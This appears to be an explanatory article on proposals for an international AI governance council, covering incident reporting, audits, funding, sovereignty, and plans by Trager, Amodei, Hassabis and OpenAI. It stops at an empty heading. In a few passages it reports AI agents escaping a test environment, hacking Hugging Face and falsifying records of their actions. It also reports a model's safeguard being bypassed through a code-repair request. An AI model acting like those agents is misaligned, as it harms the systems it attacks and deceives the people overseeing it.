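# A multilateral AI governance council: what it would do, who would pay for it, and what states would give up

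## What the council would be, and what already exists

A multilateral AI governance council is a proposed international body that would keep a shared record of AI incidents, pass audits of powerful AI models between countries, and assess global risks from AI. Most proposals also give it an income and limit its power over member states. Scholars and governments have also called it an agency, an organisation or an observatory, and "council" is a general word for all of these. No such body exists in December 2026. When Norway, Finland and other states launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) in September, they asked UN members only to "explore creating" an institution.

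### The functions and the vocabulary

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Aviation crews similarly file a report when two airliners come too close on a runway, even if nobody is hurt. US agencies already track aviation incidents and medical-device failures, but the country had no central database for AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Countries can combine their incident counts only if they count the same things, and definitions vary. The definition in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, covers events leading to harm, such as injury or disruption to critical infrastructure, so it would exclude near misses. Participants at a 2025 meeting in Athens called the existing definitions inconsistent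 and unclear, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind today's best-known chatbots. A developer is a company or laboratory that trains such models. An audit is an examination of a model or developer, including tests of what the model can do, by someone outside the company, because the company may not disclose problems itself. Several governments have set up public bodies to test AI models, known as AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

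For an audit done in one country to count in another, states would need mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's audit or licence in place of its own, as Italy accepts a French driving licence without a second test. Auditors would also have to be let in. The usual compromise is managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the audit.

In principle, assessing global risk requires less of states than the council's other functions. Experts gather and publish the evidence, and governments decide how to respond.

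Licence fees are one possible source of money. A licence is official permission that a developer would need before training or releasing a model. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, sketches a graded system. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards, and very high-risk AI could run only in a joint international laboratory. Developers could not build anything even riskier until adequate safety measures existed. The US government's executive order of June 2026 expressly disclaims mandatory licensing and instead invites developers to give officials up to 30 days of access before release, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

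Governments could fund the council through assessed contributions, which are payments that membership obliges them to make, set by a formula. States, companies and foundations could also make voluntary contributions, often for a purpose the donor specifies. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, based on revenue, output or another measure, such as a few cents on every litre of fuel sold. A penalty is money paid for breaking a rule.

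Company funding raises the fear of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without corruption, such funding can make others doubt the regulator's impartiality. SCSP, a US think tank, addressed this concern in its proposal for a forum by having member states pay most of the budget and companies pay a minority share in proportion to their market value.

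Sovereignty is a state's right to make and enforce the rules on its own territory without outside command. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a council designed to respect that right through jurisdictional certification. An international body would check whether a state's rules and regulator meet a standard, and the state would regulate the companies itself.

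### What a body can oblige a state to do

The council's authority over states would depend mostly on its legal form. A treaty body has authority only over states that have ratified its treaty, and only as far as the text goes. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, explains that under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but takes on the full obligations only by ratifying, which may require a parliamentary vote and new domestic law.

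States can take a long time to ratify a treaty after signing it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Eunews reported when the treaty opened that it needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

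Even in force, the convention would require fairly little of states regarding AI developers. Each party must apply it to its public authorities. For private companies, which build most frontier models, the text on Lagen.nu requires each party only to "address risks and impacts", and lets it declare how. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". A Conference of the Parties would interpret the treaty and follow its implementation, but it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions, as Portfolio notes.

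A non-binding forum relies on persuasion and some embarrassment, and obliges states to do nothing. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, according to Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review*, but none of them has to turn it into law. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, calling agreement among the members "almost impossible". It also reports the view of Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach for now. Forums can still influence companies indirectly through technical standards. Meeting a standard can open markets to a firm, so it may follow one even when no law requires it.

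A network of national agencies cannot command states either, but its members have some official standing in their own countries. The US and British institutes signed the first such partnership in April 2024. According to ITU, they pledged to share test data and run joint red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Each agency can share only what it obtains under its own law or with a developer's consent, so two institutes that rely on voluntary access still have only voluntary access when they cooperate.

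### The bodies that exist

| Body | Legal form | Which of the three functions it performs |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Expert panel under a General Assembly resolution | Global risk, in part: a yearly report of evidence, without policy advice |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Non-binding forum of 193 states | None: governments discuss the panel's findings |
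| Incident work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies | Non-binding framework | Incident records, in part: a common reporting format that no state has to use |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Network of national agencies | Audits, in part: joint tests, with no duty to accept a partner's verdict |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Treaty organisation based in Shanghai | None so far: access to AI, training, alignment of standards |
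| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not yet in force | None: human-rights duties for states |

No organisation keeps an incident record to which governments or developers everywhere must report. The AI Incident Database, the best-known private effort, was meant to grow into a common pool that companies and governments would fill together, but eight years on, its organisers write that this has not happened in the way they hoped. No government accepts another's audit result as its own. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, recommends a common testing framework for frontier models, but this remains a recommendation. No organisation collects licence fees or penalties for international use. Of these functions, only the assessment of global risk has a body of its own. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies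 because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, Tanner and colleagues report.

WAICO is the hardest of these to classify because it has the legal form a council would need but none of the functions. Its agreement provides for a decision-making Council, a secretariat and annual contributions on an agreed scale. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China proposed the organisation and in November became the first of its 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

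WAICO's members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. If all 38 ratify, 26 make a quorum, and 18 of those could carry a decision over the other eight. So far there has been little to vote on. Participants at a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation was more about optics than commitment, and noted that it had no Western members. But countries have not divided cleanly into two camps, since Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Norwegian-Finnish call.

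### Designs on paper

Many proposals for filling these gaps already exist. In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models by function: scientific consensus, political consensus and norms, coordination of regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and the sharing of benefits. The council fits several of these models. Like the council, the Global AI Observatory that Mulgan and others proposed in 2023 would record incidents and assess risks. It would run a standardised incident database and a registry of crucial AI systems, and publish an annual report on the state of AI.

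Audits mostly belong to the enforcement model, which people tend to have in mind when they ask for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency and its nuclear inspectors. Altman, who heads OpenAI, and others wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme falls under coordination, but it would also impose trade barriers on states without a certificate and on states whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.

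Each model has drawn its own objections, and a council that combined the models would face all of them. Roberts argues that the UN's climate panel, the usual template for a scientific body, followed almost two decades of earlier multilateral assessments, which AI lacks. Bak-Coleman and others add that researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need. On enforcement, critics point to how slowly the IAEA gained its powers. States founded it in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and it took a leading role in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968. It got stronger verification powers only in 1997, forty years after its founding, which is a long time in AI. Ho and others doubt that a coordinating body could update its standards fast enough or give states enough reason to take part.

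Maas and Villalobos warned that states increasingly prefer to extend old institutions or sign non-binding agreements. This has mostly proved true in the three years since. Governments have created a scientific panel, a discussion forum and, in WAICO, an organisation for cooperation and access. They have not created an enforcement body, which would require more of them.

### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

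- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with the US and China both present.
- April 2024: the US and British institutes agree to test models together.
- May 2024: governments at the Seoul summit agree to link their institutes in a network.
- September 2024: the Council of Europe opens its convention for signature, and UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to a dialogue on AI.
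- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- July 2025: Premier Li Qiang of China proposes WAICO.
- August 2025: the General Assembly sets the terms of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.
- May 2026: the EU ratifies the Council of Europe convention.
- July 2026: the Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva, and nine days later 29 states sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.
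- September 2026: Norway and Finland launch their call.
- November 2026: WAICO holds its first summit, in Beijing, and at the Bridgetown summit in Barbados UN Secretary-General António Guterres asks states for a risk-management framework "within the next year", in the words that The Times of Israel quotes in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

There are three positions on what should come next. Supporters of a new international body want an institution open to every state. Others would start with a smaller group of leading states because the technology is concentrated in so few places. According to the UN panel, the US and China hold roughly 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Opponents of any international body would leave the work to national governments and the institutions they already have.

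The three camps disagree first about what each function requires, such as whether an incident record is worth keeping if reporting is voluntary, or how much of a model a foreign regulator must see before trusting someone else's audit. They also disagree about whether licence fees and penalties could pay for a council or whether governments would have to. Finally, they disagree about whether a council that respects sovereignty can know enough to be useful, since it would need states' permission to gather information for its records, audits and forecasts.

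## The case for a new international body

Advocates of a new international body argue that harm from AI crosses borders, that most states cannot test the models their citizens use, that developers and governments each gain by moving faster than is safe, and that national laws leave gaps. The events of 2026 support some of these claims much better than others.

### Why national action might not be enough

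Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, explained his decision to join the Norwegian-Finnish call by saying that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation". The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports his statement alongside the year's AI incidents. In July OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during testing. Robert Trager (2026), co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, writes in *Foreign Affairs* that about 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI break-in and falsified records of their actions.

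The most famous of these attacks did not have to cross a border, because its target, Hugging Face, is an American company. But the agents got in through software flaws, and a server in Lagos can have the same flaws as one in New York. Cross-border harm is a reason for states to work together, but only a weak reason to build a new institution, because police forces already cooperate against cybercrime without a world regulator.

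The evidence that most states cannot test models is stronger. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, has said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Testers also need access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the world's best-equipped testers, yet CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that until October the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving it early access to their models. A new body could pool expertise for countries that have none, but it would also need the US government's permission for early access to American models.

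Competition can give AI developers a reason to cut corners on testing. Suppose a developer decides its new model needs three more months of testing. If its rivals also wait, everyone is safer and nobody loses ground. If they carry on, the developer loses three months of sales and research, and the world gets the rivals' untested models anyway. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies this to governments, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

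A side should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Let p be the probability it assigns to that, G what it gains by holding back alongside its rival rather than racing ahead while the rival waits, and L what it loses by holding back alone. It should hold back when pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, p has to be above 90%. An outside body that checks both sides can raise p, and this is the main thing supporters want from it.

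All of this assumes that G is positive, meaning that a government prefers a shared truce to winning the race. If it would rather win, learning for certain that its rival has stopped only makes racing more attractive. Inspectors alone cannot deter such a government. Someone would also have to make racing less attractive, through penalties or lost trade.

Some AI companies say they support coordination. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist has written in favour of coordinating a slowdown, according to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank. Fortune (2026) reported that in July staff from several rival laboratories asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development. These statements commit the companies to little, since a company can ask for coordination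 and keep training until it arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their incidents, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their own safeguards. So developers will sometimes pause without an international body, but not for long.

Governments' positions are harder to judge. Trager thinks Washington and Beijing each believe they must outpace the other to dominate militarily and economically, which would make G negative for both. But in November, Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping agreed on introducing joint guardrails.

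National law leaves gaps. Six American companies signed a White House safety accord in September, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The EU's AI Act is binding, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that it is sufficient to deal with rogue systems. But the Act works mainly through access to the European market, and it exempts testing done before a model reaches that market. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so a European firm could be the victim of a model that no one had yet offered for sale in Europe.

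The case for a new body rests mainly on the race between developers and between states. Governments could deal with cross-border harm by sharing information, with missing expertise by paying for training, and with legal gaps by copying each other's better laws. Only the race explains why capable and well-meaning governments would still fail if they acted separately. It also explains why somebody outside each country has to do some checking. As applied to governments, however, it is the claim with the least evidence, because nobody outside Washington and Beijing knows the sign of G. The proposals below differ most in what they would do about the race.

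### The joint call of September 2026

Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched their call on 21 September during the UN General Assembly in New York. The Dutch government published it the next day, so some accounts date it to the 22nd. The official text, on the Finnish president's website, fits on a page and contains three requests.

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks". A government would have to pass a law to make the testing mandatory. The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and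 convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The last of these powers is the least familiar. A capability threshold is a level of ability that states set in advance, such as the ability to design a successor model without human help. When tests show that a model has passed the threshold, the institution would call governments together to decide what to do. The leaders named no thresholds, and *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that their statement creates neither an agency nor a binding testing regime.

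"Enable verification" is also a careful phrase. It is weaker than verifying compliance, which is how Stanciuc (2026) paraphrased it in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. An institution can enable verification by publishing test methods and leaving the testing to national agencies. Støre has compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That comparison suggests inspectors, but the text that 22 leaders signed does not commit them to any.

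Those 22 represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list remains open, and more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

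The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch. For at least Britain and France, this probably reflects competing projects more than hostility. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. Emmanuel Macron has his own Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders support. He has proposed requiring companies to accept its principles before they can enter markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The absence of the US and China matters much more, since they hold most of the world's AI computing power. A verification scheme that covered only the signatories would give neither country any information about its rival.

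Three weeks later about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body with a narrower and more definite role. It would deal with models capable of cyberattacks, set containment standards for the whole industry, and keep a registry of significant security incidents that should eventually become public. Developers would at first keep frontier models "air-gapped" (physically cut off from outside networks) under independent oversight. This proposal fits the incidents better than any other, because a containment rule applies during testing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. One could agree with him and still support the containment standard, which is meant to address engineering failures.

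### The Bridgetown framework

On 23 November, at the summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year. He said it should be "globally inclusive and principles-based", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters at the close, he made a more modest call for states "to begin discussions", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

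The summit aimed for common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or other binding rules. Guterres suggested that countries might start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) summarises his opening speech, in which he spoke of shared terminology and assessments comparable across countries. He also wanted countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and to be able to test AI in local conditions, which matters where a model handles the local language badly.

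Guterres wanted shared reporting to cover near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A record limited to harm would miss cases where containment failed but nobody was hurt.

Much of the rest concerned access. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for this. Bridgetown therefore mostly addresses the shortage of testing capacity. Guterres warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards, but little in the framework would slow one. It does not yet specify whom the independent overseers would oversee,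 or what they could do if a developer refused to let them in. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and has said he will recommend the subject to his successor, who will inherit the one-year deadline.

### Blueprints from 2023

The Global AI Observatory that Mulgan and others proposed in 2023 would have six tasks. It would maintain an incident database, a registry of crucial AI systems (chosen by how many people they affect and how seriously), and shared data on the AI industry, such as its spending, location and uses. It would also publish a yearly report, convene working groups on AI's effects in fields such as jobs, education and health care, and offer governments options for laws and policies, possibly with help in drafting.

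An observatory like this could not give orders, and even its legal work would be advisory. Its proposers had the UN climate panel in mind and thought that governments needed agreed facts before they could regulate well. It would help a country that wanted to act but did not know how, though a developer deciding whether to skip three months of testing could ignore it.

In 2023, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and others described four models for the international institutions that advanced AI might need. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop advanced systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. An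 AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to models for safety research.

They acknowledged difficulties with each model. The Collaborative could spread dangerous technology along with the useful kind. The Safety Project could draw researchers away from the companies where safety work has the most direct effect, and companies might not give it their models. Only the governance organisation bears directly on the race, but they doubted that it could move quickly or attract states. Later proposals mostly follow the same pattern, in that the parts states would readily accept would do the least to change a racer's behaviour.

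### Trager's standards body

Trager's *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December 2026 is the most developed attempt to get around that problem. He sees little hope of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI for now, and proposes a standards body that states could set up within months. The proposal refines the International AI Organization that he and his colleagues designed in 2023.

The model for the council is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, rather than inspecting banks for wrongdoing, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list. A bank that mishandles a high-risk client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars,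 so many banks stop doing business in listed countries. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards.

An AI version would work in four steps. First, members adopt common standards. These might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside monitoring and evaluation of developers, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision, with the power to halt the work. Second, each state writes the standards into its own law. Third, the body certifies the states that comply and flags those that do not. Fourth, members restrict trade with the flagged states. They could refuse AI products whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and withhold goods those countries need, such as the most advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands, the optics for them from Germany, memory chips from South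 Korea, and essential chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan.

This proposal deals with the race more directly than the others. Trade restrictions lower the reward for racing, so the scheme could work even on a government whose G would otherwise be negative. Checking is also easy because laws are public, so the body could find out whether the US requires companies to report incidents without sending anyone there.

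The FATF learned from experience, though, that laws can go unenforced. Since 2013 its evaluations have judged whether a country's rules work in practice as well as whether they exist, and its assessors visit the country to check. Trager proposes collecting information from the companies that rent out computing power, which would watch for violations on their systems as banks watch for suspicious payments. Leading developers would also share information directly under agreements. A global registry of computing power could follow, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno's summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. Trager accepts that these measures would fall short of the checks in nuclear arms control and could not stop a secret state programme without chip tracking and on-site inspection.

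The arrangement for the great powers looks weaker. Trager would bring in the US and China by giving them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, with no exemption from the rules. But a core member could presumably block its own listing. The FATF, which also works by consensus, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not put Russia on its black list, although Ukraine had asked for this. Trager's better argument is that the body would be worth having even if both powers stayed out at first, because their companies would have to meet its standards to keep customers in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf.

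### China's version

China also wants an international body, with the UN at its centre. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussing, within the UN, an international institution to govern AI. It also called for respect for national sovereignty and for keeping AI under human control. Xi Jinping has since repeated the call for human control, so China's general aims sound fairly similar to those of the Norwegian-Finnish group.

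China has built WAICO, the treaty organisation in Shanghai. A former G20 sherpa who oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics assessed it in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. The assessment notes that all 38 founding members are partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China has put about $1.5 trillion into construction contracts and investment since 2013. WAICO is also to invest in infrastructure and transfer technology. The former sherpa doubts that it meets the present need for rules and institutions that can hold developers to account. For a country with few data centres, though, infrastructure may well be worth more than standards.

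The main disagreement is about verification. The Norwegian-Finnish signatories want independent evaluators to have access to models, and an institution that makes verification possible. Trager would have an international body judge each state's laws and collect data from computing companies. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the organisation's present work gives outsiders the right to examine a Chinese developer or judge its regulator. Under China's version, each government would vouch for its own companies. This would fully protect sovereignty, but it would not raise p, because an American official would have no more reason than before to believe that a Chinese laboratory had paused.

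Washington has not accepted outside verification either, and it objects much more broadly to international governance of AI. The two governments that would most need to reassure each other are both unwilling, for different reasons, to let an international body provide that reassurance.

### Whether the UN can agree

Others at the same meeting agreed with Annalena Baerbock's remark that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, told Stokel-Walker that in a more fragmented world "it's much more difficult to reach consensus". In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, voted on a draft on AI. Only 79 of the 183 states that took part (43%) voted in favour, while 57 voted against and 47 abstained.

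Supporters can fairly answer that 79 to 57 is still a majority. The Assembly can create a body without consensus, and abstentions do not count against a proposal. But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so a majority cannot oblige the minority to open its laboratories. For a council meant to slow a race, the size of the majority matters less than whether it includes the states with the laboratories.

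The stronger reply is that a body can start without every state. The FATF did, and the leaders who signed the September call left it open for others to join. In an argument summarised by PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr say collective action has worked in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy despite hard negotiations. They want middle powers to bring a common agenda to the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

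Supporters of a universal body know well that starting small can put off the countries left out at the start. The OECD's Global Partnership on AI has 46 members and is open to any country that endorses the OECD's AI principles. The former sherpa observes that many of the countries now free to endorse those principles had no part in writing them. They have some reason to prefer an organisation in Shanghai that counts them as founders.

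## The case for a smaller group of leading states

Supporters of a smaller group think most governments can contribute little to controlling frontier models, because the laboratories, chips and richest customers are in a few countries. At the G7 summit in June, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, urged the leaders to make sure that their countries produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) explains this as a reference to the US and China, the only two major AI powers. A rule that bound developers in both countries would cover most of the models that worry governments, and 150 more signatories would add little.

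### What a small group can do better

A small group needs agreement from fewer governments. The Council of Europe's convention had one ratification two years after it opened for signature, and developers release several generations of models in that time. Small groups can also be slow. G7 leaders discussed a forum on AI standards in June, and Gomez said afterwards that "the consensus was we need something", but by early December they had not created one.

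Secrecy is a better argument for a small group, because a thorough test of a dangerous model produces dangerous information. Anthropic says that in June Amazon researchers got round a safeguard in its Fable 5 model by asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. The model found the flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit them, according to the South African news site TechCentral. A full report of such a test would help any attacker who read it. A few governments that already share intelligence could probably keep it secret, but all 193 members of the UN could not. The test questions must also stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

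A small group can also enforce its rules without a treaty if its members have large markets, because each member can ban the sale of a model that doesn't meet them. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, has noted that the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel committee, which sets standards for banks, worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. When compliance is voluntary, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

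These advantages conflict when it comes to China. A group without China can share secrets, but it cannot tell Washington whether a Chinese laboratory has paused, so it does not raise p, the confidence each side needs before it holds back. Including China might raise p, but members would then share much less with each other.

### OpenAI's forum

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" to make a democratic vision of AI prevail over an authoritarian one, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). But in May 2026 the company supported a US-led body that would include China. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, lists the body's main tasks as developing safety benchmarks, sharing information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinating policy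 on high-risk uses. The body could also keep Washington and Beijing talking about safety when their relations were bad.

A month later Altman told the G7 leaders that they needed a forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. He also told them that "the citizens of the free world make the rules" (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*), which is hard to reconcile with giving China a seat.

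In his *Financial Times* article of 1 July, Altman added an incentive to join. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying the forum would make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Under that wording, China could join if it followed the rules. According to it-daily's *Global rules for artificial intelligence*, he modelled the forum on aviation standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear comparison fits the incentive fairly well, since states that accept the agency's inspections can get help with civilian nuclear power. But private companies own the AI, and the US government can stop them exporting it, so the forum could promise access only with that government's consent.

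OpenAI expects the international rules to grow out of American ones. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are moving the country towards a national standard, which would lay the groundwork for a "US-led global framework". The rules OpenAI has proposed are fairly soft on developers, since an outside evaluator would examine a model but could not block its release (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). A forum built on the same lines could prevent a country from using OpenAI's models but could not stop the company from releasing them.

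### A self-regulator or a government agency

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would start with an American institution and hope that other countries followed. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, models this Standards Body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Like FINRA, it would get most of its money from industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

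The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update it regularly. Any model that scored above a threshold would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". At first, Frontier Labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for skill in cyberattacks and biology, signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety measures. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. The developers would advise on the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret. Once the process had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough.

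The voluntary stage would add little beyond changing who does the testing, since the US executive order of June already invites developers to give officials up to 30 days of access. The compulsory stage would amount to a licence, and a private body cannot keep developers out of a market on its own authority. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires nearly all firms that trade with the public to belong to it. Hassabis writes that "formalisation could quickly follow" but does not explain who would pass the law, and the White House has shown little enthusiasm for formal regulation.

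The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral. Their support suggests that they find the tests acceptable, but it is weak evidence that the tests would restrain them. Wheeler has warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover".

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a regulator for frontier models with powers like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe planes. Every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Its power would cover only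 those four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

The two plans are more alike than the comparison with stockbrokers and airlines suggests. Amodei would let private organisations do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all want independent tests before release and a single US-led body, but disagree on how much power the government should hold.

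Amodei and Hassabis also differ on which models to test. Amodei's threshold is based on computing power, which a regulator can work out before a training run begins, so it gives early warning. But a developer can train a fairly small model on a stronger model's answers and get much of the stronger model's ability with less computing power. Hassabis's benchmarks would catch the smaller model, but only after it had been trained.

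Both plans concentrate on release, so, like the EU's AI Act, they do little about accidents during testing, such as this year's break-ins. Amodei would require companies to maintain strong security and report incidents promptly, which would help. Hassabis lists internal cybersecurity among the practices that laboratories would "be encouraged" to adopt.

Amodei has the more definite plan for other countries. He wants a coalition of democracies whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to everyone else. They would also align their safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI and refuse to use AI for repression at home. Each would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so no regulator would stand above them, and the coalition would put pressure on countries outside it. Amodei wants staying out to become less and less attractive until, ideally,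 the whole world has joined.

Trager's standards body would also use trade to pressure states, but it would judge them all by the same published standard and offer China a permanent seat. Amodei would begin with countries that share an ideology and wants tighter export controls on China from the start.

### Paris and Manchester

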